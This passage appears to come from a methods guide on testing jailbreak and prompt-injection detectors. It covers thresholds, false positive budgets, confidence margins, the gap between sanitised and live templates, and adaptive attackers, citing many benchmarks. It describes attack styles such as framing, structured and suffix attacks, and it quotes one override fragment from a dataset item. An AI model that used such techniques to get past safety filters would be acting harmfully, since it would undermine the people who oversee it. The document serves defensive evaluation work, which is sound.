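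NotInject and the pseudo-malicious prompts don't include complete jailbreak templates, so they belong in the bare harmless group, where they make the test harder. The tester still has to run the templates, because a guard that passes all 339 NotInject sentences could flag 85% of questions about bread placed inside them. A template contains many suspicious phrases and also uses them as instructions.

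### Changing the request or the framing alone

To see more precisely what a detector reacts to, the tester can compare pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of such pairs, GoalFrameBench. They divide a prompt into its goal, roughly the payload, and its framing, the way it presents that goal. A film script and a letter to a trusted adviser are two framings that could carry the same goal.

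They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreaks and harmless prompts in two ways, by changing only the goal and by changing only the framing. This produced 5,286 prompts, including the originals. Adding each goal on its own, which they call a null framing, brought the total to 6,269. From these they obtained 86,824 pairs with the same goal and different framings, and 89,419 with the same framing and different goals. They have not released the full dataset.

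Their four groups differ slightly from those in the table of invented rates, in that each fixes either the goal or the framing, as harmful or harmless, and varies the other. The pairs also depend on GPT-4.1 changing only what it was told to change. One of their example framings includes an instruction not to mention bribery or corruption, which reveals something about the goal. Swapping the request inside a fixed template gives a tester better control, because a program can confirm that everything else is identical.

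This control can be difficult to apply to fluent jailbreaks because, as Farzam and colleagues point out, some goals make no sense in some framings. A request for a bread recipe fits easily into a scene with a baker but not into a letter asking for advice about an exam. If the tester leaves out only the combinations that don't fit, the harmful and harmless requests may end up in different templates, making the comparison unfair. It is better to drop the template from both groups or choose another pair of requests.

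Farzam and colleagues used the pairs to train a technique detector called FrameShield. It turns a language model's activations into one set of numbers for the goal and another for the framing, then flags a prompt if its framing numbers are unusual compared with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. The better of its two versions was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models on GoalFrameBench, which also supplied its training data.

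In principle, such a detector should give the same verdict whatever the payload, but the separation between framing and goal was only partial. With Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained about 22% of the variation in the framing numbers, and differences in goal explained 18%. Replacing a harmful request with a question about bread could therefore change FrameShield's score even if the template stayed the same. For a technique detector of this kind, it is worth measuring the quantity in the 7-point row of the invented table rather than assuming it is zero.

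### Harmless requests in jailbreak style

The largest public source of harmless requests written as jailbreaks is probably WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced as training data. Its four types of prompt are harmful and harmless requests, each written plainly or in the style of a jailbreak. To produce the jailbreak versions, the researchers collected tactics from real users' attacks and had two language models rewrite each request using two to seven of these tactics. The dataset contains 82,728 harmful and 78,706 harmless prompts in jailbreak style.

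A separate test set has 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, all in jailbreak style. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, gives results on this set for a fast classifier at two thresholds and for a slower judge.

| Setting | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
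| Judge | 96.6% | 14.3% |

Harmfulness adds about 80 points in every row, compared with 7 in the invented example, so the model is clearly reacting to something other than jailbreak style. The judge also flagged more harmful requests than the fast classifier did at the lower threshold and raised fewer false alarms, though the difference in false alarms was only 4 prompts out of 210.

Because the test set contains no plain requests, these results can't show how much the jailbreak style contributed to the false alarms. The researchers based WildJailbreak's harmless requests on plain prompts that resemble unsafe ones in their keywords or discuss sensitive topics. A detector that flags one may therefore be reacting to the jailbreak tactics, to an alarming word in the request or to both. To separate these causes, the tester can also run the plain version of each request and add some clearly innocent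 questions, such as ones about bread, rewritten with the same tactics. The training part of WildJailbreak has plain harmless requests, but it has been public since 2024, so a detector may have been trained on them.

Published WildJailbreak figures are also hard to compare across detectors. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) used the full test set and found only one other detector with results on all of it, because the others were tested on subsets. The detection rate can change depending on which harmful prompts a subset includes. The full set has only 210 harmless prompts, so a false positive rate measured on a subset of them would be very rough.

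A borrowed dataset's labels may also not match what the detector is meant to detect. *JavelinGuard* (2025) discusses a prompt from another public test set, WildGuardTest. The prompt asks for help translating a historical novel, but it also tells the model to treat the prompt as its default mode, "overriding all previous requests". WildGuardTest labels it a jailbreak, which JavelinGuard calls an error because the purpose is academic. The prompt is harmless, so the label is wrong for testing a harm detector. But it is correct under Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2, because the prompt contains an explicit override.

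For the same reason, the tester should relabel WildJailbreak's 210 harmless prompts before using them on a technique detector.

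## Scoring the run and stating its uncertainty

A tester should first set the detector's threshold on ordinary traffic that appears nowhere else in the test. If the tester chooses the threshold after seeing how the attack templates score, the reported detection rate will be too high. With the threshold fixed, the tester should run every item and report the results for each template and each transform before combining them into overall figures.

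### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

The tester starts with a false positive budget, the highest false positive rate the operator will accept. The tester then sets the threshold at the score that only this share of ordinary prompts exceeds. With a 1% budget and 1,000 ordinary prompts, 10 prompts score above the threshold. With 200 prompts, the threshold would depend on the two or three highest scores, so the tester needs many more than 200 for a 1% budget.

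The tester should then check the threshold on a second batch of ordinary prompts, because the false positive rate may differ on new prompts. *SALLIE* (2026), which describes a detector for text and images, limited false positives to 0.1% when setting thresholds, but one version of the detector then flagged 6% of the harmless text in the test set.

The ordinary prompts also have to resemble what users send. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this with four chat models and five detectors, including MTK, GradSafe and a simple probe. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran the detectors on real users' prompts from ToxicChat. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, the flag rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

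They had used only 200 Dolly prompts, so some deviation was likely, but they estimated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. Thresholds set for MTK on equally small ToxicChat samples also came closer to the budget. The mismatch therefore came mostly from the kind of text. This mismatch had also inflated the detection rates. When the team reset the thresholds on ToxicChat, the probe's average detection rate with Llama 2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

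### A result that depends on the threshold

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a small detector that estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful and blocks the prompt if the estimate reaches 0.25. They tested it on 60 attacks in the style of DrAttack, a method that breaks up a harmful request and reassembles it inside a harmless-looking structure. The table shows how the results varied with the threshold.

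| Threshold | Structured attacks caught | Harmful prompts in general caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 0% | 95.9% |
| 0.07 | 0% | 96.5% |
| 0.06 | 33% | 97.0% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 97.6% |
| 0.04 | 75% | 98.1% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 98.7% |

Reflex-Guard missed all 60 attacks at a threshold of 0.25 and caught all 60 at 0.03. Either result would be misleading if reported alone without its threshold.

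The 100% detection rate is weak evidence about new attacks, because Ahmed and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold after seeing the scores of these 60 attacks. Some of their figures also conflict. They say the attacks mostly scored between 0.019 and 0.023, but a threshold of 0.03 would miss attacks in that range. They also report no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts at 0.03. If their results at 0.25 come from the same prompts, those results imply about 120 false positives, and lowering the threshold cannot reduce that number.

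They suggest using 0.03 only for prompts with certain patterns, such as a claim to be doing research, and keeping 0.25 for the rest. Testing this would require ordinary prompts from people who really are doing research, since they would get most of the extra false alarms.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

Any detector with an adjustable threshold can catch more attacks by flagging more prompts overall. To compare two detectors fairly, the tester sets both to the same false positive rate on the same ordinary prompts, then compares their detection rates. If one is a language model judge that answers only yes or no, the tester can measure the judge's false positive rate and set the other detector's threshold to match.

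Tehabsim and colleagues did this at budgets of 1% and 5%, with thresholds based on real users' prompts. The table gives their results for Llama 3, averaged over twelve attack families. Windowed perplexity measures how improbable each stretch of text is under a language model.

| Detector | Detection rate, 1% budget | Detection rate, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 41.6% | 68.3% |
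| GradSafe | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK comes first at a 5% false-positive rate, but at 1% the probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK. The better detector therefore depends on the false-positive rate the operator will accept, and the tester should set that rate before the run. The researchers warn against reading their results as a ranking, partly because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models.

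Many papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. This avoids having to choose a threshold, but it also means the AUROC can't show how a detector will perform at the threshold an operator uses. With Llama 3, MTK had a higher average AUROC than the probe (0.962 versus 0.938), but the probe was much better at the 1% budget.

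Detection rates may not be comparable even when the false positive rates are close. The SAA family of attacks adds an optimised suffix to a template. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a measured false positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Reporting detection at several thresholds near the false positive budget helps readers see any such jump.

### Results for each template and transform

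MTK averages 74.2% with Llama 3, but it flags 95.6% of the prompts from one family and only 1 of the 500 SAA prompts. A grid with a row for each template and a column for each transform would show this difference. Each cell should give the number of items flagged and the total, and the flip rate can go in a matching grid. If the test includes harmless requests without templates, those results need their own grid, because the correct verdict on them is different for most detectors.

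The tester then has to decide how to combine the cells. Tehabsim and colleagues gave each attack family equal weight, so a family of 19 prompts counted as much as one of 500. For MTK with Llama 2, this gives 57.0%, while pooling all the prompts gives about 51%. Neither figure estimates the share of real attacks that MTK would catch. In a sanitised set, the number of variants per template is usually arbitrary, so weighting templates equally makes more sense than pooling. The tester should choose the method before seeing the results.

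A large grid will also contain differences due to chance. Suppose two detectors are equally good and a tester compares them on ten transforms, treating a difference as real if chance would produce it only 5% of the time. If the ten results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference will look real. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this. It counts every comparison in the run, including any the tester might prefer not to report.

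### Why more variants add little

A tester with 40 templates can easily make thousands of items by applying transforms and changing the harmless request. AMTSO discusses the same shortcut in antivirus testing, where a tester turns 1,000 malware samples into 10,000 by running them through ten packers. AMTSO says "you only have the number of samples you started with", because the packed copies of each sample all do the same thing. The copies can show which packers a product supports, but they add no new malware. Testers are tempted to count them anyway because some clients want a certain number of samples.

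Variants of a jailbreak template may add a little more than that, because a detector can catch some and miss others. How much they add depends on how similar the verdicts are within each template. Suppose there are *n* items, with *m* variants of each template, and let *ρ* be the correlation between verdicts on variants of the same template. If *ρ* is 0, the verdict on one variant gives no information about the others. If *ρ* is 1, the detector always gives every variant of a template the same verdict. The usual correction, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Kish, is:

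design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

effective sample size = *n* / design effect

Take 40 templates with 50 variants each, or 2,000 items, of which the detector catches 90%. If all the items were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 2,000 items give about as much precision as 78 independent items. The margin grows by a factor of √25.5, or about five, to 6.6 points. The table gives the margin for other correlations and designs.

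| Templates | Variants of each | Correlation | Effective sample size | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 0 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.1 | 339 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.5 | 78 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 50 | 1 | 40 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.5 | 80 | 6.6 |
| 80 | 25 | 0.5 | 154 | 4.7 |

Quadrupling the number of variants of each of the 40 templates barely changes the margin of error. Doubling the number of templates to 80 and halving the number of variants of each reduces it to 4.7 points with the same total number of items.

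Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions that share a rule was about 0.9, which widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery by Gemini models, the correlation was only 0.17, but 8,830 responses still gave only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. Neither study involved jailbreak detectors, so testers should estimate the correlation from their own results.

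Some evidence suggests that it can be high for jailbreaks. The 500 SAA prompts in *Beyond AUROC* all contained the same request, so the researchers built another 850 with a different request in each. MTK's detection rate with Llama 2 was 11.4% on the first set and 11.2% on the second. The shared wording and suffix style seem to have mattered far more than the request.

An item sent to a judge five times is still one item. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported problem responses for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but counted affected prompts, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A report should state whether its counts refer to templates, items or individual verdicts.

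Ordinary traffic has the same problem if many prompts come from a few users. When used to set a threshold in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 25,028 partial answers to 500 questions were equivalent to only about 812 independent answers by one estimate and about 1,300 by another. Taking one prompt from each user or conversation avoids most of this problem.

### Calculating the margin

The simplest approach is to calculate a detection rate for each template and treat the 40 rates as the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula for groups of different sizes and recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of items. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

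Another option is to resample the results. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of models against social engineering, resamples its 20 families of scenarios 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the variants of each family it draws. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. It describes variation among the scenarios the researchers wrote, and the paper warns against treating it as a guarantee for real use. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests a probe for prompt injection, likewise notes that its intervals leave out uncertainty about the choice of templates.

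Forty templates is fairly few for these methods. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that corrected margins tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) also found in simulations that the standard correction gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and it recommends Bayesian methods instead. The 6.6-point margin in the example may therefore be too small, especially if several of the 40 templates were edited copies of one original. The tester should treat such copies as a single group.

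When two detectors judge the same templates, the tester can get a smaller margin of error by analysing the difference between them on each template. Suppose each detector has a margin of 6.6 points. The margin for the difference between them would be 9.4 points if they judged separate sets of templates, but 6.6 points if they judged the same set and their results had a correlation of 0.5. An 8-point lead would be distinguishable from chance only in the second case.

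These margins don't account for mistakes in the labels. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models' responses to jailbreaks, automated evaluators labelled 37.9% of acceptable responses as violations and 16.4% of violations as acceptable. If a test of a response filter relied on such labels, its results could be badly wrong however many items the test had. The benchmark started from only 24 requests, and MLCommons plans to enlarge that set because it is the smallest sample in the process.

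### Perfect scores

The margin formula fails when a detector catches everything or flags nothing. At a detection rate of 100%, it gives a margin of zero, as if the tester had proved that the detector never misses.

A better question is how low the true rate could be while still giving a perfect score reasonably often. If a detector catches each item with probability *p*, it catches all *n* independent items with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest rate that the result leaves plausible:

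lower limit = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 out of 60, the limit is 95.1%, so the detector could still miss about one attack in 20. The detector would have to catch 299 out of 299 to support a detection rate of at least 99%.

This calculation assumes independent items, but Reflex-Guard's 60 structured attacks may have been close variants of one another, since their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.008. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into this type of formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model that includes the correlation. But the correlation can't be estimated from the results if the detector catches every item, so the tester can count templates instead. If a detector catches every variant of all 40 templates, the lower limit on the share of similar templates that it would catch completely is about 93%.

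If a detector flags none of *n* clean prompts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested a set of keyword and pattern rules for prompt injection on 200 attacks, made by combining five templates with eight kinds of payload and five ordinary texts. The rules caught 128 of the attacks and flagged none of eight clean prompts, which leaves an upper limit of 31% on the false positive rate.

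In the same paper, Munirathinam reports that the rules did much worse on some other harmless text. They flagged 3 of the 339 NotInject sentences (0.9%). On two tests for AI agents, they flagged 11 of 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo (11.3%) and 56 of 176 from AgentHarm (31.8%). The eight clean prompts therefore established little about how often the rules flag harmless text.

A detector would have to flag none of about 3,000 independent ordinary prompts to support a claim that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Comparing two low rates takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Running both systems on the same prompts may reduce this number.

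### How many alarms are real

An operator who has to investigate alarms will want to know what share of them are real attacks. This share, called the precision, depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are attacks. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would produce 1,089 alarms per 100,000 requests. Only 90 of those alarms would be real, a precision of about 8%. Catching every attack would raise the precision only to about 9%, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless requests. The table gives the precision for other base rates, with the detection rate still at 90%.

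| Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

A set of templates can't supply the base rate of attacks, because the tester decided how many to include. Precision measured on such a set is therefore misleading. Reflex-Guard reports a precision of 95.2% on a test set of 2,568 harmful prompts and 2,000 harmless ones. These figures imply that if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, and the detection and false positive rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of alarms would be real.

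Public data doesn't help much either. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic. Operators also can't estimate the base rate from the detector's own alarms when attacks are rare. In the example, the detector flags 1.09% of all requests. If its false positive rate were 1.09% instead of 1%, it would flag just as many with no attacks.

The operator could instead have people read a random sample of real requests. The sample has to be large, since finding no attacks in 3,000 requests would still be consistent with a base rate of one in 1,000. Until then, the tester can report the detection and false positive rates and give the precision for several possible base rates, as in the table.

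## Checking sanitised results against real attacks

A sanitised score indicates how well a detector handles real attacks only if the detector treats a template the same way whichever request it contains. The tester can check this by running each template once with a harmless request and once with a harmful request from the live set, then comparing the verdicts. This step, called calibration, needs only a small live set and a few people with access to it.

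### Running each template in both forms

The sanitised and live forms of each template should differ only in the request. The tester therefore matches the requests in length and grammar and keeps the detector's version, threshold and settings the same. The tester should run both forms on the same day, since a company can update a hosted detector without announcing it. The staff who run the live form need only pass on an identifier and a verdict for each template, so nobody else has to handle the harmful text.

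Suppose a tester runs 40 templates through a technique detector, which should flag all of them in both forms. The counts in the table are invented.

| | Flagged in live form | Missed in live form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in sanitised form | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Missed in sanitised form | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

The detector flags 36 of the 40 templates (90%) in sanitised form, but only 31 (77.5%) in live form, with real requests. A tester who ran only the sanitised form would expect 4 misses instead of 9.

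All the evidence about this gap comes from the seven templates with different verdicts. If the form made no difference, each of the seven would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would occur one time in eight. The gap may be due to chance, so the tester should run more templates before relying on the 90%.

The six templates flagged only in sanitised form need further checking. The harmful request may have been slightly longer and pushed some of the jailbreak wording into a different segment. Or a language model acting as judge may have refused to process the harmful text and returned no verdict, which the tester's software then counted as not flagged. Waibl and colleagues leave items without a verdict out of their rates, but count a prompt as flagged if the company hosting the model blocks it. Whatever rule the tester adopts, the results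 should include the number of missing verdicts.

The detector flagged the template only in live form, so it may have reacted to the harmful request instead of the template. Sending the request on its own would help settle this. The tester should also retest all seven disagreements with several other requests, because one unusual request can change a verdict.

### When the sanitised set can stand in for the live one

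Matching totals don't show that the detector gives the same verdict on the sanitised and live forms of each template. If it flagged six templates only in sanitised form and another six only in live form, the totals would be equal even though the verdict changed on 12 of the 40 templates. The tester should therefore compare verdicts template by template. In the report's example, they agree on 33 of 40.

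The sanitised set can replace the live one in routine tests if nearly every template gets the same verdict in both forms and the few differences don't mostly go one way. The tester should set the limit on disagreements before the run. If the limit were two in 40, for instance, the detector in the example would fail. Even with no disagreements, about 7% of similar templates could still get different verdicts, by the calculation used earlier for perfect scores. The substitution is also justified only for the detector version and settings used in the calibration, and for templates of the same kind.

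A set that fails can still help the tester notice changes in the detector. If a new version misses the sanitised form of some of the 30 templates that the old one flagged in both forms, the tester should repeat the live run. But even if the new version still flags all 30 in sanitised form, it may have become worse at catching them in live form.

The tester can also use a small live run to correct a large sanitised one. Suppose the 40 templates were a random sample from 400, and the detector flags 85% of the 400 in sanitised form. In the sample, it caught 30 of the 36 templates that it had flagged in sanitised form and 1 of the 4 that it had missed. The estimated live detection rate is then

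0.85 × 30/36 + 0.15 × 1/4 = 0.746, or about 75%.

This is a rough estimate, partly because the second fraction depends on only four templates.

None of this works for a harm detector, which should pass the sanitised form and flag the live one, so close agreement between its results on the two forms is a bad sign. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, so their false positive rates are in effect flag rates for sanitised items and give an idea of how much detectors differ.

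| Detector | Jailbreaks with harmful requests flagged | Jailbreaks with harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% |

Lakera Guard is a specialised detector, and the others are general-purpose models that the researchers asked to judge harm. The sanitised score would have underestimated Lakera Guard's live score by 13 points, whereas in the invented example it was too high. It would have underestimated GPT-5.4's live score by 74 points, because the model was judging the request. These columns are not a proper calibration, because the harmful and harmless prompts were not matched pairs. One dataset used ten harmful requests and only one harmless one.

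### Templates that appear later

Calibration uses templates that the tester already has, so it can't show how well the detector will do on attacks written later. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of dated prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* and ran it unchanged on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A calibration in the first month could have shown almost perfect scores in both forms without revealing the later decline.

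Regular retraining prevented most of the decline. With false positives held to 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, and a version retrained every week caught 99.7%. The weekly version was retrained on its own predictions, yet did as well as one retrained on human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly and the detector started with a month of labelled data. When the researchers started it with only a week of labelled data and allowed 0.3% false positives, it caught 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for a version retrained on human labels.

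Entirely new kinds of attack are harder to detect. The team tested the same detector on two families of automatically optimised prompts absent from its training data, and it caught 9% of one and 12% of the other.

The rise to 5.5% may not hold for other detectors. The data is from 2023, and the researchers used votes on a website to simulate daily use of most of the jailbreaks. But a tester can look for the same effect by comparing a detector's results on templates that appeared before its release with its results on later ones. If it does much worse on the later templates, its results on the earlier ones are a poor guide to how it will handle current attacks.

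### Templates from another source

A detector can also do worse on attacks from an unfamiliar collection, even if the attacks are no newer. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He scored the probes by AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

He first used ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The same dataset can therefore appear in both training and testing. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. He then held out one whole dataset at a time and trained on the rest, and the AUC fell to 0.912. Given a harmless prompt and a malicious one, the probe scored the harmless prompt higher in about 4 of 1,000 pairs under cross-validation, and in about 88 of 1,000 when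 tested on held-out datasets. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The datasets were easy to tell apart, which partly explains the gap. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. The probes in *False Sense of Security* benefited from a similar shortcut. However, the gap was still 12.5 points among five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. The pooled figure of 0.912 may exaggerate the problem slightly, because it comes from ranking together the scores of separately trained probes, which may not be on quite the same scale.

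A calibration on 40 templates from one website may not hold for templates from elsewhere. To check, the tester can collect templates from two unrelated sources, calibrate on one set and test whether the agreement between live and sanitised verdicts holds on the other.

If a language model writes the harmful requests for a live set, a detector from the same model family may do too well on them. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model acting as judge caught about 97% of the harmful prompts. This looked suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of them. After a different model paraphrased the machine-written prompts, the judge's score fell to 94%, while no other detector's score changed much.

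### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Real attackers can keep changing a prompt until the detector lets it through. As Fomin notes, Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that attacks adapted to their targets got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

A fixed set of templates can't reproduce this, in live or sanitised form, because nobody revises the templates in response to the detector's verdicts. If a detector catches 95% of the prompts in the set, a persistent attacker doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of success. An operator who needs to measure performance against persistent attackers has to pay skilled testers to attack the detector under controlled conditions, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

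### Why sanitised prompts barely test response filters

Sanitised prompts can reveal false alarms in a response filter, but not misses. If a template contains a question about bread, the model answers with a recipe. The filter should let the recipe through, but a filter that can't detect harmful responses would also let it through.

One of Piet and colleagues' detectors first checks whether the model's response is harmful and stops if it isn't. Otherwise, it removes the payload from the prompt, substitutes ten known harmful requests one at a time, and flags the prompt if the new responses cover at least five kinds of harm. At a 1% false positive rate, this detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response, but only 81.5% of all attempts. Some of the attempts it missed were real jailbreaks with harmless or mildly harmful payloads. If every payload were a harmless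 question, such as one about bread, the detector would stop at the first step and catch almost nothing, however well it worked on real attacks.

Stand-in topics help a little. If the filter flags an answer about repotting a fern when houseplant advice is banned, it is at least receiving the response and applying a policy to it.

Waibl and colleagues tested response filters on real harmful text. They used a model without safety training to produce 1,300 pairs of requests and responses, 1,000 of them harmful, which they describe as their most sensitive dataset. One researcher reviewed 200 of the harmful pairs. The team did not check whether harmful instructions were accurate, because a filter should flag them either way. The five best systems caught between 94.3% and 96.1% of the harmful responses. The system that caught the most also flagged 6.9% of the harmless responses, while the other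 four flagged 0.3% or less. A sanitised test could not have produced these detection rates, but the requests contained no jailbreaks, and a filter may do worse when a template makes the model answer in character or in an odd format.

### Templates that produce poor answers

A detector may flag a template that is of little use to an attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) scores jailbreaks on the quality of the model's answers as well as its willingness to give them. To measure quality separately, the researchers tested the same jailbreaks on harmful requests, using a model that would answer them without a jailbreak, and on harmless requests, using a model with safety training. In both tests, the jailbreaks that made models most willing to answer also tended to make the answers worse. Unusual encodings often seemed to have this effect.

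Catching a template that ruins the model's answers raises the detection rate without preventing much harm, and missing one does little damage. A tester could therefore report separate detection rates for these templates and for those that preserve answer quality. Telling the two apart doesn't require a set of live attacks, because the harmless half of the *StrongREJECT* experiment is a sanitised test. The tester can put school maths questions into each template and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions alone.

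The tester has to run this check on the model that the detector protects, because jailbreaks reduce the capabilities of stronger models less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found an average loss on standard tests of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. A template that ruins a weaker model's answers may still be worth detecting when the detector protects a stronger one.

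### BELLS and what a sanitised version would miss

Two published tests with real harmful prompts give a clearer idea of what sanitising leaves out. One is BELLS, a benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues. It starts with 990 plain requests, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and the harmful ones cover 11 subjects with 30 requests each. The researchers turned these into more than 5,000 jailbreaks of three kinds. Some changed or encoded the text, others used role-play and story templates, and a few came from a language model that revised its prompts after each attempt. Of the jailbreaks with harmful requests, 3,557 used stories or role-play, 548 changed or encoded the text and 60 came from the language model.

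A sanitised version would not have shown which plain harmful requests a detector lets through. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, for example, flagged none of the 30 plain requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A stand-in topic would also have hidden the differences between subjects. Llama Guard 4, a harm detector, caught 87% of the plain requests about fraud but 43% of those about privacy. A test with a ban on houseplant advice gives a single detection rate, which would not show that gap.

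Sanitised items can show how a detector treats harmless requests inside jailbreaks, which the BELLS score does not measure. Half of the score depends on detection and half on avoiding false alarms, but the false alarms come only from plain harmless requests. Mariaccia and colleagues left out harmless requests inside jailbreaks because they consider the correct verdict ambiguous. LLM Guard therefore has a false positive rate of 0.0%. Yet in a post about the benchmark, the researchers say that some detectors flag any question in a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe. That overstates how often the detectors in their tables flag such templates, since they also missed many jailbreaks, but a few sanitised templates would be enough to expose the behaviour.

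BELLS also shows how quickly live results can become outdated. Its researchers ran their tests in January and February 2025 and concluded that general-purpose models were better than specialised detectors. In Waibl and colleagues' 2026 tests, the specialised detector Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests, the highest share, with no false alarms. The best general-purpose model caught 93.5%, not significantly fewer. The two benchmarks used different prompts and mostly different detectors, so progress may not explain the whole change.

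### A test with 417 matched pairs

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined five public datasets, removed requests with similar meanings and kept 417 harmful ones. They paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial has a counterpart about the history of bomb technology. They then applied ten attack methods to the harmful requests, targeting seven language models, and ran six filters on the prompts and, where possible, the responses.

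Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. Their results for the original requests, without any jailbreak, make this less reassuring. They report the following flag rates in the 2025 version of the paper.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless counterparts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
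| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

Prompt Guard flagged everything, so its near-perfect detection of the attacks does not show that it can distinguish them from harmless requests. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that also detected most attacks but flagged one harmless request in seven.

Mariaccia and colleagues got the opposite result with Prompt Guard, which flagged only 0.6% of their plain harmless requests. Different settings may explain the difference, but neither paper settles the question. The early version of Prompt Guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and injected instructions, so a tester who counted both as flags could get a much higher rate than one who counted only jailbreaks. Xin and colleagues would probably have found the problem in their setup if they had sent one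 ordinary question before the run.

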